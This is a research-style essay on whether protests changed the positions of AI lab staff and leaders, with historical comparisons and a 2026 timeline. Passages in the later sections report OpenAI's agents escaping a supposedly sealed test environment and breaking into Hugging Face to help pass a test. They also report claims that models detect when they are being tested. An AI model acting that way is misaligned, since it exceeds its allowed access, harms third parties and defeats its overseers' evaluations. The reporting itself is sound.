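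The 2023 letter and statement belong partly to both sides of this comparison. They were public demonstrations, but they drew attention largely because famous scientists and executives had signed them. When YouGov mentioned the technology leaders behind the letter, support for a pause was at least 8 points higher than in the other surveys that spring. One would expect this gap if the signatories' reputations influenced respondents, but the surveys may also have differed in other ways.

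If so, a protest might reach the public most effectively by getting someone inside a lab to speak out. The researcher who resigned from Anthropic got national coverage that few marchers could expect. Reuters reported that he left because of his fears about AI, and it did not mention the protests outside.

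## What have protests done to the people inside the organisations they target?

In the best-documented cases, protests rarely persuaded people inside the organisations they targeted. Protesters have spent decades outside weapons laboratories, drug companies and seed firms, and researchers have interviewed many of the people who worked there. When an organisation changes its policy after a protest, its staff may have come to agree with the protesters. But its managers may also have given in because refusing would have hurt them more, or they may have improved the company's image without changing what it does.

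### Blockades at a nuclear weapons laboratory

Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California have designed nuclear weapons since 1952, and are in some ways the closest parallel to AI lab staff. These highly trained people did absorbing technical work that outsiders feared could destroy civilisation, and many of them thought their work made the world safer.

About 7,000 people demonstrated at Livermore over two days in 1982, according to the Online Archive of California's *Finding aid to the Livermore Action Group records*. Police arrested 1,360 of them, more than three times the highest turnout estimate for any AI march of 2026. Fewer people came in 1983. A participant recalls in Waging Nonviolence's *Livermore, thirty years on* (2012) that police still arrested about 1,100, and that most stayed in makeshift tents at the county jail for two weeks because they refused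 two years' probation. The organisers feared that each blockade would be smaller than the last. They held none in 1984, and their group dissolved in 1985.

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had been an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco, moved to Livermore in 1987 to study the weapons scientists there. Three years earlier he had debated one of them, a weapons designer, at a high school and been struck by how much he liked him. His two and a half years of fieldwork led to the book *Nuclear Rites* (1996). MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that he came to see weapons work as "important and honorable", but in the book passage it quotes, those words describe the designer's view. The debate clearly affected Gusterson, but there is no sign that it changed the designer's mind.

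### What kept the scientists at work

Many Livermore scientists believed in deterrence. They thought nobody would ever use bombs as powerful as theirs, and they saw a moral difference between nuclear weapons and napalm, which armies did use. Some had marched against the Vietnam War, according to *Inside the Bomb Factory*, MIT Technology Review's 1997 review of Gusterson's book. Protesters who accused the scientists of not caring about peace were therefore unlikely to trouble them. Anthropic argues that careless competitors would set the pace if it paused alone, which gives its staff a similar defence.

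Secrecy also kept the scientists away from their critics. Security rules stopped them discussing their work with outsiders, including their spouses. One woman learned what her husband's project was only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. Employees also avoided anything that might look suspicious, such as a meeting of peace activists. The researchers who stopped to talk to the hunger strikers outside Google DeepMind in 2025 had more freedom to do so.

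The job itself also gave scientists reasons to stay. One told Gusterson that the laboratory was "the ultimate toy shop". Its staff had clever colleagues and excellent equipment, and they didn't have to spend time applying for grants. In *At Peace With The Bomb*, a physicist who spent an entire career in the weapons establishment adds high pay, job security and generous pensions. Leaving was also difficult, because scientists might not be able to show a new employer what they had done.

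Gusterson argued that nuclear tests also strengthened the scientists' belief that competent people could control these weapons, because each success required them to overcome huge technical obstacles. A protester who warned of catastrophe was contradicting what the scientists thought they had learned from experience.

### Who was troubled, and who left

Gusterson described three scientists who had watched nuclear explosions above ground. One called the result "spectacular". Another felt a heavy sense of foreboding and continued to have misgivings. The third crouched in terror and wet himself, and eventually stopped working on such weapons. The explosion itself moved him, and protesters could not reproduce that experience with leaflets.

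Donald King, an administrator, quit and joined the anti-nuclear movement. In a passage from *Nuclear Rites* reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, he said most employees had taken their jobs because they needed work and the pay was good, and had never thought much about whether the work was moral. Such employees might be easier to persuade than a scientist who has thought through the case for deterrence, because they have no argument to defend.

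Religious criticism hurt some of the scientists more. Three-quarters of the scientists were active Christians, and MIT News reports that some suffered greatly when local churches attacked the laboratory. Yee (1998), reviewing *Nuclear Rites*, writes that Livermore's churches took a very different position from their national organisations, so the criticism may have come from churches elsewhere in the region. Either way, it reached these scientists through a community they already belonged to, yet many of them kept working.

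Protesters can get credit for a resignation that had other causes. Peter Hagelstein, the physicist whose theory was the basis for a planned X-ray laser weapon, left Livermore in 1986 for a teaching and non-military research post. He refused to discuss his reasons, but colleagues said he had problems with the management style, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Project Dealt Blow as Key Scientist Quits* (1986).

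The same laser caused an open split at the laboratory, where Roy Woodruff accused his fellow scientists Edward Teller and Lowell Wood of being too optimistic about it. The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* reports that the energy secretary, John Herrington, complained that opponents of the missile defence programme were exploiting the row. Woodruff helped those opponents, but his complaint was about whether the laser would work as promised, and he did not share the protesters' moral objection to nuclear weapons.

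The movement did have a few supporters with inside knowledge. Marylia Kelley told Physics Today that she founded a local watchdog group in 1983 with people including a Livermore retiree and a computer scientist from Sandia, another weapons laboratory.

Gusterson concluded in his dissertation, *Testing times*, that the laboratory was weaker by the end of the 1980s. He attributed this to the movement, Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union and a decade of internal scandals, and there is no way to measure how much each contributed. Scientists and managers were already adapting their case for weapons work to a world without the Cold War.

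His fieldwork may also understate the protests' effect, because he arrived after the largest blockades and mostly met scientists who had stayed. He would have missed, for example, any graduate who turned down a job at Livermore in 1983 because of the protests.

### How protesters slowed German drug companies without convincing them

The movement against genetic engineering in 1980s West Germany also failed to persuade the people it targeted, but it influenced where their companies invested. In *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) studied six leading drug companies, using news reports, company documents and interviews with 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists.

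The companies had been among the first to explore commercial uses of genetic engineering. Activists compared an escape of modified bacteria to nuclear contamination and linked genetic screening to Nazi eugenics. Executives and company scientists rejected these claims in public and in private. Labour leaders saw the activists as a threat to jobs, while customers kept using imported genetically engineered medicines. A federal law passed in 1990 allowed much of what the activists opposed.

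The movement made biotechnology awkward to support inside a company. A former head of research told Weber and colleagues that some scientists hid their work from their children because the children's teachers would criticise it. Scientists his company had sent to its American laboratory came back unwilling to do biotechnology in Germany. Executives had other projects to protect, and those who might have fought for biotechnology became less willing to use their influence on it.

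The protests also helped employees who disliked biotechnology for their own reasons. At Bayer, Hoechst and BASF, which made chemicals as well as medicines, some researchers had trained in organic chemistry and feared that molecular biology would make their skills less valuable. Managers of chemical divisions wanted biotechnology's funding for their own projects. Both groups could now cite public opposition as a business risk, whether or not they agreed with the protesters.

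Delay was the most concrete risk. Activists demanded public hearings, handed residents ready-made objection forms and sued companies. One executive's rule of thumb was that going 50% over budget in development cuts a drug's total return by 10%, while launching a year late cuts it by 30%.

An invented example shows why this mattered more to some companies than to others. Suppose a biotechnology drug would return 100 on time and 70 if it were a year late. A second biotechnology drug would return 90 on time and faces the same risk of delay. A chemical plant would return 80 and faces no delay.

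| Average return | 10% chance of a year's delay | 80% chance of a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| First biotechnology drug | 97 | 76 |
| Chemical plant | 80 | 80 |
| Second biotechnology drug | 87.3 | 68.4 |

When delay becomes likely, a company that makes both chemicals and drugs switches to the chemical plant. A company that makes only drugs still chooses the first drug, because both drugs have become less attractive. Executives at companies that made only drugs also tended to think that biotechnology was the future of their industry and that they had to take part.

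The six companies behaved roughly as this example suggests. Hoechst waited four years or more for approval in Frankfurt, where its $37 million plant stood idle. In 1988 its board decided to make future biotechnology investments outside Germany. Bayer set up production in Berkeley, California, that year, and BASF put its main future biotechnology research centre near Boston. Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim, which concentrated on medicines and were further from the centres of protest, largely stayed in Germany and launched new products in the 1990s.

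Schering is the most informative case because it changed course. It was based in Berlin, where activists were strong, and at first it mostly held back from commercial biotechnology. In 1989 new managers took over who saw Schering as a drug company. They began to sell its chemical businesses and bought two American biotechnology companies, even though the protests in Berlin continued.

Weber and colleagues studied only six companies, so they can't fully separate these influences. The companies that retreated tended to be larger and more diversified, and activists targeted them more. Executives looking back may also have blamed activists for their own poor decisions. Part of the pressure also came through government, even though the study ends before the federal law took effect. In the state of Hesse, a Green environment minister blocked Hoechst's permits until a new government reversed the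 decision. The protesters had helped put him in office, so some of what looks like the direct route was the public route at a local level.

The retreat was also mostly a move abroad. Splitting research and production between countries made product development harder and slower for Hoechst and Bayer. But the protests also pushed some genetic engineering to California, which would have disappointed any activist who wanted to stop it everywhere.

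### Supermarkets and genetically modified crops

A decade later, European campaigners against genetically modified crops pressured the shops that sold the food. Iceland, a British supermarket chain, dropped genetically modified ingredients in March 1998, and other major European supermarkets and manufacturers had done the same by the spring of 1999. That June, European governments began a halt on new approvals that lasted several years. The activists did this without huge crowds, though they had help from Green parties in government and from public alarm over mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep.

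Supermarkets could drop genetically modified ingredients without believing that the crops were dangerous, because switching cost little and shoppers saw no clear benefit from the modified ones. National bans had begun in 1997, so the supermarkets added to a change that was already under way. Their decisions are not evidence that the campaigners were right, and most scientists consider the approved crops safe.

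Some activists went further and destroyed crops in test fields. One British wheat trial needed £180,000 of extra security. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though the halt on approvals also gave companies less reason to run them. PauseAI's code of conduct requires members to obey the law, which rules out anything similar.

A boycott is much less likely to stop AI development. AI is part of so many products that customers would struggle to avoid it, and people who use a free chatbot have no payment to withhold. The labs have been willing to lose money for years in the hope of building something far more valuable. OpenAI lost about $540 million in 2022 while developing ChatGPT, so a fall in sales would not have removed its reason to train larger models. Customers might still win a smaller change, such as a new safety policy, as they did when YouTube changed its recommendation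 system in 2019 after public pressure over videos that drew viewers towards extremism.

### Share prices and good deeds

Investors may react to a protest even when managers don't. In 2007 the sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule published a study of protests against American corporations between 1962 and 1990. They measured abnormal returns, the difference between how a company's shares moved on a given day and how they would have been expected to move. If the market rises by 1% and a company that normally follows it falls by 0.5%, its abnormal return is −1.5 percentage points, or $150 million for a company worth $10 billion.

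King and Soule found that protests did more damage when they concerned workers or consumers and when they attracted more news coverage. Companies that the media had already covered heavily were less vulnerable, perhaps because investors had other information about them. This suggests that protests may do less damage to OpenAI, which also gets heavy coverage.

A fall in the share price shows that investors expect trouble, but not that they or the managers have accepted the protesters' argument. Managers can try to remove the trouble without conceding to the protesters. Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Brayden King reported in 2013 that companies facing boycotts tended to publicise more of their good works afterwards, which diluted the bad publicity.

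Suppose protesters ask a lab to delay a model, and the following week the lab announces a grant for safety research. The grant may do some good, but the model still comes out on time. Telling a real concession from public relations requires checking whether the lab did what the protesters asked, then checking again a year or two later, when reporters have stopped covering the story.

### Google's employees and Project Maven

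In 2018 Google's staff won a concession that outsiders would have struggled to get. Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and objects in drone video. After the work became public that March, more than 3,000 employees signed an open letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project. About a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published AI principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons.

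These employees had advantages over a crowd outside the building. They knew what the company was doing, Google needed their skills, and each signature showed other employees that they were not alone. At Livermore, a scientist with doubts could not easily learn whether colleagues shared them. The Google employees also asked for something their managers could deliver, since Google made most of its money from advertising and could drop one military contract without changing its business.

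Nothing suggests that the letter turned Google's leaders against military work in general. The company said in 2018 that it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. In February 2025, less than seven years after making the promise about weapons, Google removed it from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the new version, arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

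Maven is therefore a good example of a concession under pressure. The staff changed what Google did, and for several years the company accepted a limit that it might otherwise have avoided. But when its leaders changed their view of military AI and competition, they could easily withdraw the promise.

### Would the same pressures work at an AI lab?

The German protests did the most damage at companies whose leaders were already divided and could invest in other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic look more like the drug specialists, because advanced AI is their whole business and an executive who opposed it would have no other division to favour. Google is more like Hoechst because it has many other businesses, although its leaders also see AI as essential to those businesses.

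But lab leaders can agree on building advanced AI and still disagree about how fast to go. An executive who wants three more months of testing could point to a crowd outside, just as the German chemists pointed to public opposition. The protest could help her win without changing anyone's opinion of extinction risk. Outsiders would find this influence hard to detect, because the company would probably describe the delay as its own decision.

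Protesters in Germany could also use the permit system, since a drug company needs official approval to open a plant. An AI lab can train a new model without local approval, but the data centre has to be built somewhere. Data centres may therefore be the nearest equivalent to Hoechst's plant in Frankfurt, especially now that so many Americans oppose them in their own area. As with drug plants, a company that cannot build in one place would probably look for another.

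The biggest difference between the AI labs and the older targets is that protesters may have more allies inside the labs. Campaigners against modified crops had no obvious allies at Monsanto, the largest seed company. Some AI lab employees took their jobs because they were afraid of AI, and many signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026. They are in a stronger position than Livermore's few dissenters because they can organise openly and the labs compete to hire them. In one respect they are in a weaker position than Google's staff, because a lab cannot give up training better models as easily as Google gave up Maven.

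The size of the demand therefore matters. A lab gives up relatively little by letting a government institute test a model before release. It also gives up little by promising to pause if every competitor does, as long as those competitors are still racing. Protesters have a realistic chance of winning concessions like these from executives who disagree with them. A lab would give up far more by pausing its most important project, and protesters didn't win a concession that large in any of these cases from a company that had no other business to fall back on.

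## Have lab staff and leaders changed their position since 2023, and why?

Lab leaders have changed what they say in public more than what their companies do. The clearest case is Amodei, who called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, then wrote in September that AI companies had to slow down. Insiders who explain such changes mostly cite AI's faster progress, and some cite the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company. They hardly mention protests.

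### What the leaders thought before the marches

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement in May 2023, when PauseAI had only just held its first small protest, so street protests can't explain why they accepted that AI might cause extinction.

They did not conclude that labs should stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the pause proposals of 2023 "made little sense back then". He thought the labs would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could have learned little from them about how a dangerous system would behave. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

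On this account, Amodei could fear extinction and keep training models without contradicting himself. But he gave the account three years later, and it justifies what his company did at the time.

Amodei also criticized some campaigners in his January essay, warning against "doomerism" and complaining of people who had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was caricaturing people more worried than himself. Amodei wrote his essay a few months after Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic, which had evidently not won him over to that kind of activism.

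### What researchers and lab staff believe

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from the research group AI Impacts. In late 2023, it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. The median was the same in a smaller survey the year before, although the pause letter and the extinction statement both came out between the two surveys.

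These surveys included academics as well as people at companies, so they don't show what staff at OpenAI or Anthropic thought. Nobody seems to have published a survey of a random sample of lab staff. The best substitutes are the names on open letters and the impressions of people who work at the labs.

Some current and former lab staff think the labs' leaders are more frightened than they sound. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear privately. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported both remarks.

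If Coxon and Marks are right, a leader could change his public stance a great deal without changing his beliefs, by admitting what he already thought. But both were worried themselves, and worried people may hear more about their colleagues' fears than other employees do.

The beliefs that clearly changed were about how fast AI is progressing. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years testing AI capabilities at Google, called the recent pace "a shock". Max Kaufmann of Anthropic said progress was much faster than he had expected even a year earlier. Painter had observed earlier that people who came to expect rapid progress rarely cared more about safety as a result. But by the summer of 2026, some lab employees cited rapid progress as their reason for wanting a way to slow down.

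### The order of events in 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Hassabis answers "I think so" when a journalist raises a collective pause |
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause if it lacks adequate safeguards |
| March | Trazzi's group marches in San Francisco |
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos model |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for an option to slow or pause AI development |
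| 11 July | Trazzi's group marches in San Francisco again |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a short waiting period and a delay in training |

In February, Anthropic gave up a promise that might have required it to stop developing dangerous AI. Reichstadter, a protester, had demanded five months earlier that it stop. Anthropic's leaders still worried about AI, but they no longer wanted to commit to pausing while competitors continued.

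That same month, before anyone had marched through San Francisco, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. They asked their leaders to refuse to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. The letter was about military use, not extinction, but it showed that staff at rival labs could act together.

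Anthropic's new position in June, a call to slow AI development, followed a jump in what its models could do. In April, it revealed that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. The company was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* gives the same reason for the call.

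OpenAI was more cautious at first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, a day before Anthropic's post, OpenAI argued that no single lab, company or special interest group should decide how fast AI develops, and that democratic governments should set the rules. OpenAI neither ruled out a slowdown nor asked for one.

Altman's language changed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what it thought was a sealed environment. The agents reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them pass the test, and broke in to get it. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. A week after the disclosure, he said that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

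### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing the automation of AI research.

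The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later if they had to, but they did not ask any lab to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

This let people with quite different views sign. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz praised the drafters for separating preparation from action and for writing "pacing" where campaigners had written "pause". The wording won more signatures but makes each one weaker evidence of support for the protesters' demand.

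The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the statement on the day of publication, in *Pacing the Frontier*. It listed 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 at other companies. Mowshowitz quotes slightly later counts, which Andrew Trask compared with each company's staff numbers on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn |
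|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The last row is doubtful, because some signatories worked in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. If the staff figure covers only DeepMind, fewer than 1.9% of DeepMind's employees signed.

About 96% of staff at these companies had not signed by that evening, but not all of them disagreed with the statement. In *We Should Slow Down* (2026), one supporter explains that he missed the petition because he was on holiday. Others may not have seen it or may have worried about their careers. Senior people were more likely to sign. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, several of Anthropic's co-founders, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

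Some of the companies also backed the statement. Anthropic supported it openly, and OpenAI agreed that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Google told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was committed to developing AI "safely and securely" (*More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Meta would not comment to Gold (*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Mowshowitz noted that Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

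Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. It is not known how much the company changed, or whether it made the request milder. But any such help makes the letter quite unlike the Google staff's letter against Project Maven, which asked their chief executive to reverse a decision. Anthropic employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were agreeing with Amodei, who had also signed it. That made signing safer, and may help explain why a larger share of staff signed at Anthropic than at the other labs. The letter is therefore better evidence of what senior people were ready to say in public than of a staff revolt.

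### The reasons signatories gave

Seventy of the 1,134 signatories left a public comment. The table sorts these comments by the main reason in each.

| Main reason | Comments |
|---|---|
| Labs and countries are racing, so they can only slow down together | 25 |
| The risks are serious, and managing them takes time and care | 19 |
| AI is advancing faster than safety work or society can keep up with | 14 |
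| It is better to prepare the tools before a crisis | 5 |
| Governments or the public should oversee AI | 5 |
| No clear reason | 2 |
| Protests or public pressure | 0 |

Many comments mix several reasons, so another reader might put some of them in different rows. The zero is more certain, because nobody mentioned a march, a hunger strike or pressure from voters. A few signatories wanted the public to have more of a say. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, for example, wrote that democratic decisions were impossible unless the public and policymakers had the information they needed. One anonymous Anthropic employee described public opinion, but only to complain that many people outside the labs still thought talk of AI's capabilities might be marketing.

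These comments are weak evidence that protests had no influence. Only one of the 70, by Walker Smith of Meta, mentioned the break-in at Hugging Face, although OpenAI had disclosed it a week earlier and both Altman and Amodei have said how much it affected them. If 69 commenters left out an event that mattered so much to the industry, some could also have left out a protest that had influenced them. The signatories were also writing to persuade Washington, and might not have wanted to credit protesters who had chanted expletives about Altman and Amodei that month.

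The comments support the idea that employees were waiting for one another. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination would become possible once people at labs in China and the United States could see that the others also wanted to slow down. Both men hoped to have the same effect on the labs as the first speakers in Granovetter's model, but with more than a thousand people speaking at once.

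### Coxon resigns and Amodei writes

Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" and resigned six weeks later. He wrote in a series of posts that AI developers sincerely thought their technology could wipe out humanity this decade. His announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. That makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise Anthropic's value, although he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

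Coxon told Axios that models were becoming harder to monitor, partly because they could detect when they were being tested. He left because of this and the pressure to win. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he feared that racing would eventually force companies to do so. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he believed researchers see the dangers clearly but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. NDTV reported that he also thought the world might need a temporary ban on improving models.

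Coxon's resignation matched what some protesters had been asking for, since people at the July march were expected to shout "Quit Your Job". But his stated reasons came from his work. Fortune (2026) points out that safety researchers had also been resigning in public for years, mostly from OpenAI. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Benton said the companies were "underinvesting in safety" and planned to test AI models from outside the companies.

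Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but described Anthropic as a "more responsible player", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm*.

In the essay, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He also thought a slowdown had become more useful than it would have been in 2023, because researchers could learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong.

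Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. The day before the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that he had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down but doubted that competitors would coordinate (Devor, *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*). Musk wrote "Dario is right" and Hassabis also expressed support, so within a few days longtime competitors had said roughly the same thing.

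None of them promised to pause if the others did. Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down, and proposed that labs keep training models at a slower pace while outsiders checked their safety work. But in a second essay on 30 November, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

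### What the labs have done differently

Some conduct has changed too. Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The pause was a response to a specific failure, and OpenAI did not wait for its competitors to pause too.

In September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators at Anthropic would have desks, passes and company computers, could speak directly to employees, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not delete a finding just because it was unfavourable. Infobae points out that this lets others see what Anthropic is doing but doesn't slow it down.

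The November announcement did involve some slowing. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The company also promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it in research to improve later ones. Amodei wanted a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the 14-day wait absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50, but now thought 85 would have been more accurate. He supposed that AI might need six more generations of improvement to reach a critical level. The six waits would then total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the law Amodei wanted.

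So Anthropic has accepted some delay that it did not accept in January, but much less than it thinks a law should require. It isn't clear how much of the six-week delay it would have chosen anyway for technical or commercial reasons.

### Looking for signs of the protests' influence

Trazzi has claimed that chief executives were listening to the protesters, in which case one might expect insiders to mention the protests. Amodei, Altman and Coxon all explained themselves at length, and each named events inside the industry instead. This is stronger evidence against Trazzi's claim than the lack of any mention of protests in 70 short comments, because Amodei set out to explain what had convinced him. But people don't always know what has influenced them, and chief executives have little reason to admit that protesters did. Financial Express (2026) reported after the July march that the companies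 had not directly responded to the group's demands.

If protests changed minds at the labs, the labs that faced the most protest should also have changed first. Hassabis fits this prediction best. He gave his favourable answer in January 2026, a few months after the hunger strike outside his London office and before the year's major incidents, so the incidents can't explain it. But there is no evidence that the strike prompted it either, and few of his staff signed in July.

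The other labs fit this pattern less well. The March marchers went to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but xAI was missing from the letter. The San Francisco marches did not stop at Meta or Thinking Machines, yet the chief scientists of both companies signed. Stop AI had repeatedly protested at OpenAI, but Anthropic called for an option to slow down before OpenAI did. Long before the marches, Anthropic had attracted employees who were worried about AI, so its high share of signatories probably reflects whom it hired.

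Protest would be a more convincing explanation if leaders had changed their position before the new capabilities and incidents. Anthropic's call in June came more than two months after the March protest and before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. But it also came after Mythos's hacking skills had become known and AI was doing most of Anthropic's coding, and the company gave AI's growing role in its own research as its reason. OpenAI's clearest change came after both the July protest and the disclosure, and Altman cited the break-in.

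The dates are also consistent with a delayed effect. Some employees may have first thought seriously about slowing down when protesters stood outside their office, but not acted until the break-in gave them a reason to. If so, both the protest and the break-in would have been necessary. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the published record would look much the same if it had.

### Other explanations for the change

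New capabilities and incidents best explain the change. They account for its timing and the reasons insiders gave. They also explain why staff at Meta and Thinking Machines were alarmed, as well as staff at the labs protesters had marched on, since everyone in the industry could see the same advances. They don't explain why worried people acted together by writing a joint letter.

Organising by insiders helps explain that. Employees had practised acting together in February, and they circulated the July petition before publishing it. Once well-known scientists had signed, others could follow more easily. This also fits Coxon's claim that many people were already privately afraid. An outside protest might have encouraged the first organisers, but none of them has said so.

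Commercial interest probably shaped what the leaders asked for. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing everyone down. A company in front may gain from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The timing also fits this explanation, since OpenAI and Anthropic both filed for a stock market listing in June, the month in which Anthropic first called for an option to slow down.

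But an executive who was sincerely afraid would make much the same request, because he would also expect reckless competitors to overtake him if he stopped alone. Giving something up without waiting for rivals would be better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's six-week delay is a modest example. Coxon's resignation is a stronger one, but it is evidence of his own sincerity, not that of his former employers.

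Politics may also have mattered. Nolan reports that American officials had spent two months restricting the release of both companies' models with few clear rules, so the labs had a practical reason to want an agreed system. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Coxon's resignation and that year's hacks ensured Amodei's essay would be well received. That could explain why Amodei published it when he did, even if he had been worried for months.

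Protesters may also have influenced the labs through recruitment, and lab leaders might not recognise that influence as protest. In his November essay, Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practices after a few candidates did this. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name such practices to please Anthropic. But if Amodei is right, a protest that led a few sought-after graduates to ask in job interviews about a pause could affect a lab without persuading any of its existing staff.

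The evidence favours capabilities and incidents as the main cause of the change, with insiders turning private worry into a public position, though Trazzi's claim remains possible. Researchers could learn more by interviewing the 867 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" under their own names, asking when each first supported a way to slow down, whether they had spoken to a protester before then, and what their colleagues were saying at the time. They could then compare staff who had worked beside a protest with staff at offices that never had one.

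## Does public pressure reach the labs through lawmakers, customers and investors?

Public anger about AI reached politicians and companies in 2026, but most of it concerned data centres, jobs and military contracts. Dozens of towns voted to restrict data centres, and the industry spent heavily on elections and its image. There is much less evidence that the anger made labs develop dangerous models more carefully.

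### How much a march moves a politician

A march can show a politician how many people care about an issue, what they want and whether they are likely to persist. *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) tested which of these matters most by showing staged television reports to 269 Belgian politicians in spring 2015. About two-thirds of those contacted took part, including 12 ministers and six party leaders.

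Each report lasted about a minute and covered a march in Brussels for a faster and more humane asylum process. Wouters and Walgrave varied the number of marchers and their message, behaviour and plans. Every politician watched two versions and answered questions after each about how important the protest seemed, how far they agreed with it and whether they would act, for example by asking a question in parliament. The table shows how many points each change added on a scale from 0 to 10.

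| Change in the report | Importance | Agreement | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 marchers instead of about 500 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| One clear message instead of several | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Calm marchers instead of broken windows and arrests | No clear effect | 0.38 | No clear effect |
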